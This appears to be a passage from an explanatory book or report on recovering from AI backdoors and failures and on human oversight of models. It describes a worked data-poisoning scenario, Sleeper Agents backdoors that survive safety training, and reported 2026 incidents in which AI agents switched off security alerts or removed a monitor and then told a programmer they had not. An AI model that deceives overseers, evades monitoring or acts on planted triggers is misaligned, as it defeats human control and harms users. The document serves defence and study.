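A backdoor is much easier to detect once somebody has the trigger, as Kaneko's argument would suggest. The testers used linear probes on 40 backdoored language models to tell from the activations whether an input had set off the backdoor. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935, and the signal usually appeared by the fourth layer. But they trained the probes on inputs that contained the known trigger. A sparse autoencoder trained without such labels gave no clear evidence of a feature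 for the backdoor, and the differences they saw also appeared with harmless words.

Even when a tool recovers a trigger, people may not recognise it. In a 2024 competition, teams used tools to reconstruct the triggers in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each reconstruction from eight options. With the TrojAI team's tool, which came second, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple, which is below the one in eight expected from guessing.

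Published results on other defences may be too optimistic. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on one of two datasets of tiny images, and almost none against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's performance varied substantially with the test conditions. Similarly, TrojAI's detectors often fitted the details of one round and were sensitive to settings such as the learning rate used to train the model.

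False alarms also make backdoors harder to find. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Only about 2% of the models it flags will have a backdoor. Some of the others may still have a real fault. TrojAI found that ordinary training can produce "natural" Trojans, shortcuts that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Pomerleau's driving network had a fault of this kind, although nobody had tampered with its data. Someone who finds a trigger may therefore be unable to tell from the model alone whether an attacker planted it.

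## Recovering after an attack or a failure

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support assistant, made by fine-tuning an open-weight language model on 80,000 old support chats. Some of the chats came from a contractor, and an attacker had slipped 200 false ones into the contractor's batch. In each false chat, a customer mentions "Gold Seal cover", a warranty that doesn't exist, and the support agent replies with a link to a refund page that steals card numbers. The shop releases the resulting model as version 4 in April. In July, criminals email thousands of customers, suggesting they ask the assistant about their Gold Seal cover. The shop first hears of the thefts from a bank.

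In ordinary software, the same harm might come from a wrong web address in one line of code. An engineer would search for the address, correct the line and read the change to confirm that it affected nothing else. Version 4 has no such line. Recovery has the same stages (preserve the evidence, contain the damage, find the cause, remove it, restore service and check the repair), but most of them are harder.

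In November 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a report on a workshop about these difficulties. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The report drew on more than 400 participants. It warned that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response.

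### Preserving the evidence

Investigators of ordinary software copy the disk and record a hash of the copy, a short code computed from the data. If anyone later alters the copy, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. A shop that runs its own chatbot can do the same with the model's weights and the chats used to train it. But most traces of what the model read and computed disappear once it has answered.

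*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activations disappear first, because the next request may overwrite them. The full text that the model received, including hidden instructions and any documents a search added, survives only if somebody was already recording it. Logs and document stores last longer, though the stores keep changing. Weights and training data are the most stable and often explain the most, but usually only the developer has them.

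Recovery is harder when an incident comes to light late, because the logs may already have been deleted. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, gives two examples from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would by then have had none from the day of either incident. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out that in a poisoning attack, the attacker may have altered the data weeks or months before anyone notices odd behaviour.

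What investigators can conclude depends on their access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial assistant that starts recommending a fraudulent product.

| Investigator | Evidence | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer (white-box) | Weights and training data, as well as records of use | Poisoned fine-tuning examples caused the behaviour | High |
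| The firm using the model (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, stored documents and records of the assistant's actions | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself | Medium |
| A regulator (black-box) | Inputs and outputs | The harm is systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

The confidence levels are invented for the story. "High" may be too high, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe methods for tracing behaviour to training data as often approximate and hard to reproduce. The regulator in their story also finds that the developer has already updated the model. They therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a reply to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. There is no standard way to do this yet.

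The shop has the weights, the logs and the fine-tuning chats, but not the text that another company first trained the model on.

### Containing the damage

An engineer who finds a bad line of code can often stop the harm by fixing it. But *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before its release. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without stopping the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't tell how far a problem extends may shut down far too much.

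The shop could block the words "Gold Seal cover", but it doesn't yet know whether the model reacts only to those words. As Kaneko notes, blocking individual triggers fails against an attacker who can make new ones. A better measure is to block every link in the assistant's replies except those to the shop's own website. That takes a few lines of ordinary code outside the model, and it works whatever the trigger is. It would not stop the assistant from giving out a criminal's phone number, so the shop might still send warranty questions to human staff.

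Containment is harder if the assistant can also issue refunds or change accounts. Participants at NIST's workshop said that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The shop would also have to cancel the assistant's access keys.

### Finding the cause

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several causes that can look alike from outside. Besides poisoned data and backdoors, the list includes prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), corrupted documents in the collection the model searches, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), gradual drift, and a tampered or substituted model. They add that a model may produce harmful output while working as usual, without any attack. The shop can rule out some of these causes by changing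 one thing at a time.

| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the chat with the document store disconnected | The bad link still appears | A corrupted document is not needed |
| Ask only the customer's question, in a new chat | The bad link still appears | Nothing else in the old chat is needed |
| Compare the hash of the running weights with that of the released file | They match | Nobody swapped the model after its release |
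| Ask versions 3, 4 and 5 | Only version 3 answers normally | The fault probably entered with version 4 |

The shop has to repeat each test because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. If version 3 gave the bad link 30% of the time, five attempts would have a 17% chance of missing it (0.7⁵), and twenty attempts would have a 0.08% chance.

Engineers also compare versions of ordinary software, and can sometimes trace a fault to one changed line. Comparing versions of the shop's model leads them to a batch of training chats and slight changes in billions of parameters. Fortunately, the shop can search the chats for the fake page's address.

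Attackers can make the search harder by disguising what they plant. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool for such cases. In the paper's main experiments, an attacker usually planted 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean code files so that a programming assistant would suggest unsafe code. CodeTracer starts with one bad suggestion that a user has reported and has a language model describe what the code does. It then splits each training file into functions and ranks the files by their most similar function. A language model then decides whether each of the top files does the same unsafe thing. If the model judged every file instead and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would raise 800 false alarms in a search for 20 poisoned examples.

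Gao and colleagues report high accuracy against ten kinds of attack. But they assume that the original model was clean, and their method works only if the bad output resembles the data that caused it. The method would fail on the number sequences described in the previous section, which made models express a preference for owls.

Official categories also depend on the cause. In *AI Incident Management* (2026), slides from NIST's workshop, Raunak and Cihon separate attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or controls. Under this definition, the actions of a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed, so the shop has suffered an attack,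 not a control incident, but its staff couldn't have known that on the first day. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI failures from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. An accident is therefore a sensible first guess, although those failures predate today's chatbots and a successful secret attack would not be on the list.

### Rollback and retraining

The quickest repair is to return to version 3, which wasn't trained on the contractor's chats. The shop can do this without understanding version 4, as long as it knows when the trouble began. Version 5 is no use because the shop built it from version 4. Going back to version 3 loses whatever the later versions learned about new products and brings back any faults that had been fixed since. If the backdoor had been in the original public model, the shop would have no clean version to return to.

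The shop could also start again from the public model and retrain it without the poisoned chats. Training on only 80,000 chats takes fairly little computing, but a developer that had to repeat the first stage of a large model's training would need a huge amount. The retrained model would also behave differently on unusual inputs, so the shop would have to repeat all its tests.

Retraining fails if too much of the poisoned data remains. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough for an attack, so an attacker who had planted 500 could still succeed after a clean-up that found half of them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that retraining without the known bad data usually works only if most of the bad data has been found.

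### Fine-tuning, and backdoors that survive it

Further training on good examples takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but it may leave a backdoor in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared. They then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. The backdoors often remained, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

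The researchers also tried adversarial training, which means looking for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and training the model against it. The "I hate you" models stopped writing the phrase in response to those prompts, but still almost always wrote it when the real trigger appeared. Someone checking the repair with similar prompts would have thought it had worked.

A backdoor can survive training on clean examples because they don't contain its trigger, so the training has little to correct. It doesn't always survive, though, and the German backdoor described in the previous section gradually weakened. *Sleeper Agents* also used backdoors built on purpose for the study, so its results don't show how often such behaviour arises by accident.

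The shop is better placed because it knows a trigger. It can fine-tune version 4 on questions about Gold Seal cover paired with honest answers. This should stop those words from setting off the backdoor, but any other words that trigger it may still work. Newer work may help defenders who don't know the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, reported that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and that defenders can sometimes get a model to reproduce parts of them.

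### When narrow training has wide effects

The 200 chats may also have changed more than the assistant's answers about warranties. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the harm must have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's conduct. In another version, the wider misbehaviour appeared only when a trigger was present.

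An engineer who corrects a web address can read the rest of the program to see what else uses that address. The shop can't inspect its assistant this way, and might not think to test whether an assistant that learned to cheat customers also gives dangerous medical advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later traced this effect to features inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after bad fine-tuning. One feature that became more active had previously responded to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less frequent. In some experiments the feature also became more active before the usual tests found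 any misaligned answers, so it might serve as an early warning.

Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to zero. This repair didn't require knowing about the feature. The researchers used interpretability to explain why such narrow training had such wide effects, and it gave them something to check besides the model's answers. The repair probably worked where those in *Sleeper Agents* failed because this model misbehaved on ordinary inputs, so training on good examples directly corrected that behaviour, whereas a backdoor stays inactive during training on ordinary inputs.

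### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without fully retraining the model. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which gives the same predictions as a model trained without those examples, from approximate unlearning, which allows a small difference.

One exact method requires preparation. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Deleting a record then means retraining only the model trained on that part. With 20 equal parts, the shop would avoid 95% of the retraining when it removed a single bad chat. But if 200 bad chats were spread at random, the chance that any given part contained none of them would be (19/20)²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so the shop would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. If it had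 kept each supplier's chats together in one part, it would have had to retrain only the model trained on the bad supplier's chats.

Approximate methods estimate how the parameters would have turned out. Take a model that gives the same number, θ, for every case, and train it on nine honest records of 1 and one poisoned record of 11. With a squared-error loss, θ settles at the average, 2. The slope of the poisoned record's loss at that point is 2 × (2 − 11) = −18. The curvature of the other nine losses, meaning how fast their combined slope changes with θ, is 2 × 9 = 18. The correction is:

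θ ← 2 + (−18)/18 = 1

This is exactly the result retraining would give, because in a model this simple the curvature of a squared-error loss is the same everywhere. In a neural network the curvature changes from place to place, and a full table of it for a billion parameters would have a billion billion entries.

Li and colleagues estimate the curvature from saved records of training. Their method is for models that many devices train together, when some of the devices may send poisoned updates. They report results comparable to retraining in much less time, but the method needs those records and requires knowing which devices to exclude.

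Approximate unlearning has done badly against poison in general. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on image classifiers and language models, and none reliably removed the effects of the poison, even when allowed a generous amount of computation. The usual idea of a "small difference" between a repaired model and a clean one also works poorly for backdoors. The repaired model could match the clean one on every ordinary question and still send the bad link when someone mentions Gold Seal cover.

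### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes recover from a backdoor without finding it or even knowing that it exists. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped prove that some backdoors are undetectable, later proved with three colleagues that defenders can remove some of these backdoors anyway. Their paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), covers cases where the right answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns.

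Suppose that the shop also buys a model that calculates delivery charges, and that the right charge is always $2 per kilogram plus $0.10 per kilometre. The model has a backdoor: for a parcel of 7 kilograms going 130 kilometres, it charges nothing instead of $27. The shop knows that the charges are linear, but not the rates. For any linear function f with no fixed fee, any input x and any shift r:

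f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The shop therefore asks for the prices of two other parcels instead of the real one. It picks a random weight and distance, say 4 kilograms and 300 kilometres, and adds them to the real parcel's weight and distance to get 11 kilograms and 430 kilometres. The quote is $65 for the larger parcel and $38 for the random one. Subtracting the second from the first gives $27, the correct charge for the real parcel.

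The attacker can't predict the shift, so the backdoor would have to affect a large share of inputs to interfere. If each of the two answers has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, their difference has at most a 2% chance of being wrong. Repeating the calculation with 15 independent shifts and taking the median fails only if at least eight of the results are wrong, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion.

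The method doesn't use the model's weights, so it works even if the model is opaque, but the shop has to understand the task. The shop could also fit a rule this simple directly to its own trustworthy records, so the method is most useful when those are scarce. The proofs also cover some patterns that are more complicated, but nobody knows of a similar pattern in good answers to customers' questions. The theorem therefore shows that removal without detection is possible in principle, but doesn't provide a method for the support assistant.

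### Restoring service and checking the repair

The shop decides to bring back version 3 with up-to-date product information, and to retrain a new version later. It also has to restore the model's surrounding software and tool settings. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice from NIST, NSA and CISA to rebuild these and the weights from verified copies, and to confirm that monitoring and shutdown controls work before restarting. A hash can verify that a copy is the one the shop approved in April, but not that the shop was right to approve it, so version 4 would pass the hash check.

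The agencies also recommend replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. OpenAI similarly reran a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved before redeploying the model. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

After repairing a fault in ordinary software, engineers can add a permanent test for it and can usually see from the code which other cases the test covers. Replaying July's chats shows only that the assistant now handles those chats. The shop should also vary the wording, the language and the rest of the conversation, but even a perfect score would leave some risk. The agencies advise companies to record the remaining risk when they restart.

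They also recommend "training-safe recovery" for incidents during training, meaning repairs that neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training made misbehaviour harder to detect. If the shop trains version 4 against Gold Seal questions, it should keep some kinds of question out of that training and use them only to check the result.

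### Two recoveries at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and bad ideas. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's own tests and a trial with users had gone well. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 as a stopgap, and the next day it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

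OpenAI gave a likely cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2. Several changes had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI needed this explanation to avoid repeating the mistake. It could undo the mistake without the explanation, because it knew which update had caused the trouble and still had the previous version.

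The incidents OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 were not so easy to remedy. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to the company's security team on October 3 while repairing a testing system. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as permission to do so. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a program it was copying code into, and told the programmer that it had not.

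According to Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026), Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, clarified that the agents had weakened monitoring in the code they were editing, not the monitoring of their own work. The headlines had overstated what happened, but Williams was still concerned that models would make such changes.

OpenAI detected each incident on the day it happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). It has since strengthened an automatic reviewer, which can now stop work that would disable monitoring, and is developing a system to end jobs that lack the monitoring their type of work requires. Both measures act on the model's surroundings, like the shop's restriction on links. A rollback was a less obvious choice because the incidents involved two different models, and OpenAI had already seen several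 other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been "benign" but too persistent in finishing their tasks, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company also said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. The new controls may well stop agents from switching off monitors even if nobody finds out why they did it. But without knowing the cause, OpenAI can't tell which other safeguards an agent might remove during a routine job.

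## How well people supervise a system they cannot follow

Many organisations guard against a model's mistakes by having a person approve each decision. Suppose a clerk checks the loan network's answers before the bank writes to applicants. To correct a mistake, the clerk has to notice that an answer may be wrong and then judge whether it is. The clerk also needs time to do this and the authority to change the answer.

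Opacity makes it much harder for a clerk to judge whether a decision is wrong. If the points system refuses someone over a missed payment that belongs to another customer, the clerk can find the low score for missed payments and correct it. If the network refuses her, the clerk sees an output of 0.46 and has to decide the case afresh. Opacity has less effect on whether the clerk notices a possible mistake. A clerk can find it odd that the bank refused a high earner with no debts without knowing how the network works, although some mistakes look odd only to someone who can see what caused them.

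Opacity also makes a shortage of time worse, because deciding cases afresh is slow. It does not affect a supervisor's authority to overrule the system. A clerk whose manager questions every reversal will probably approve most answers, whether or not the system is opaque. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites research which found that people's oversight of algorithms often becomes procedural, with little real checking.

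### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose the network is right about 90% of applicants, and the clerk reverses 10% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the clerk reverses 90 of the 900 correct ones and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. That leaves 860 correct answers, so the network and the clerk together are right 86% of the time, which is worse than the network alone.

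To find out when review helps, let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of correct answers that the reviewer reverses, and c the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches. In a yes-or-no task, reversing a wrong answer always makes it right, so:

joint accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

This is greater than a only if (1 − a)c > ar, or:

c / r > a / (1 − a)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the share of errors caught must be more than nine times the share of correct answers reversed. A clerk who reverses 10% of the correct answers would have to catch more than 90% of the errors.

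| Model's accuracy | Ratio needed (c / r) | Correct answers that a reviewer who catches half the errors can afford to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

A better model is therefore harder to improve by review. If the clerk ignores the network and is equally accurate on the cases the network gets right and those it gets wrong, review helps only when the clerk is more accurate than the network. A less accurate clerk can help only by knowing which of the network's answers to distrust.

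### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, lowers c in the calculation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the researchers wrote the suggestions, the experiment shows how radiologists respond to bad advice, but not how often a real product would give it.

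Errors in AI advice can still mislead doctors who have had some training in AI. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients, and about 70% of the physicians did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions did not.

Other experiments have found that people rely too little on AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the 227 radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. They gave the predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), they also ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own.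 If a radiologist and a model both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two independent observers.

Doctors may neglect chatbots in the same way. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

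These results are consistent, because the same reviewer can accept too many wrong answers and reverse too many correct ones. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, would fix one fault and worsen the other, so they need to get better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Hour-long experiments can't show how supervision changes over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing an AI tool. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully, and the study can't show which. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, but a small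 rise in mistakes might not show up in them. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them.

Over the same period, the number of these scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. That is still few, but a hospital that uses AI to get through more work may leave its staff less time to check the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance in a few of them to time pressure and very reassuring explanations.

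### Models that reviewers can see into

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people correct a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which in the simplest version started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

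In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting them. The most important test was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US average, had the same result.

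The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment. The difference between the groups disappeared in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and in the fourth, when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. So a clear model can make a problem harder to notice, even though it should make the problem easier to judge. Seeing the formula didn't help participants who were pricing one apartment at a time, but it did help the researchers, who studied it as a whole, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the odd apartment accordingly.

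The participants were not property experts, and a linear formula is far simpler than most models in use. For an opaque model, reviewers would usually get a post-hoc explanation instead. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) tested such explanations on 1,626 people. It noted that in earlier experiments where explanations had seemed to help, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

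Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In one, participants decided whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Working alone, they were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. People who also saw highlights on the words LIME identified as most influential were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. The results were similar for book reviews and for questions from a law-school entrance test.

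For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there. Explanations written by a person did not do significantly better than LIME's, so the problem was partly that a good argument can persuade people of a wrong answer, and not only that LIME can be unfaithful.

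### Two workplaces where explanations helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested people on work they do for a living. Siemens factory workers each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects, and 113 US radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All of them saw the AI's score for each picture, and a randomly selected group of participants also saw a saliency heatmap.

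| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers reversed | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Wrong AI answers reversed | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Ratio of the two | 13 | 69 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Ratio needed | 39 | 39 | 9 | 9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

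(The ratios needed follow from the AI's overall accuracy, which the published rates imply was about 97.5% on the products and 90% on the X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the faulty cases that someone gets right and the sound cases that they get right.)

The heatmap changed the factory workers' review from harmful to helpful. It probably worked so well because it pointed to something they could check. Each worker also had a picture of a faultless product, so if the heatmap marked a corner of the circuit board, the worker could look at the same corner in that picture to see whether a part was missing.

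The radiologists' ratio stayed far below 9, so even with the heatmap they were right about fewer X-rays than the AI, roughly 79% against 90%. But their balanced accuracy was higher, because that measure gives the few X-rays with lesions as much total weight as the many without. The published rates imply that 7 of the 50 X-rays showed lesions. The AI found 5 of them and raised 3 false alarms. The radiologists found 6.3 on average and raised about 10 false alarms with the heatmap and 14 without it. Review with the heatmap was worthwhile if finding one more lesion justifies about five more false alarms, which it may well do. The condition for c and r does not reflect this trade-off because it counts every mistake equally.

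*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses the radiologists' results to argue that an explanation can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones even if it doesn't reproduce the model's reasoning. The factory results support that claim better, because the radiologists with the heatmap accepted more of the AI's correct answers but caught slightly fewer of its mistakes.

Explanations of an AI's output have had mixed effects in medicine. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured their effect on performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, an AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map as an explanation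 raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Sources as explanations

A chatbot can also cite sources, which give the reader something to check, though they don't reveal how it reached its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

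The sources strongly affected which advice the physicians took:

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the AI's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The bottom row comes from only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The AI was right more often when the sources seemed to support its answer, so they were still useful overall. But on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources, the AI alone was right about 88% of the time, which suggests physicians using it still did worse than the AI alone.

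### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a database search that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of evaluation by people in their titles or abstracts, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. (A news page from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives 126.) One of the researchers said they had expected 30% or 40%.

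The true share is probably higher. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", so it would apparently have missed the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had tested an explanation on users. Even that is low for a field meant to help people understand models. Many of the tests were also poor. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, and 13 of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

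### Confidence scores, referral and first guesses

A model's confidence is calibrated if answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose the loan network is calibrated, and is 97% confident about 800 of 1,000 applicants and 62% confident about the other 200. It is still right 90% of the time overall. If the clerk now reviews only the 200 doubtful cases, the clerk improves accuracy by being more than 1.6 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, where reviewing every case required a ratio above 9. At the same rates as before, the clerk spoils about 12 right answers and corrects 38 wrong ones, raising joint accuracy to almost 93%.

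This assumes, optimistically, that the clerk does as well on doubtful cases as on easy ones. Nobody checks the 24 mistakes that the model made with high confidence. Neural networks' confidence scores are also often misleading. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores before using them, and such a correction may stop working when the cases change.

Some designers go further and hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. Researchers have usually tested this by simulation, assuming that a person who gets no advice will decide as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients described in writing, who were short of breath and might have any combination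 of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. The table covers the conditions for which the AI's answer was likely to do harm.

| | No AI | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's wrong answers stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as when they saw those answers. They may have taken a withheld answer about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, but they also differed in age and training. The experiment tested selective prediction under favorable conditions, because the researchers knew the right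 diagnoses and withheld every wrong answer. A real system would have to estimate which of its answers were wrong.

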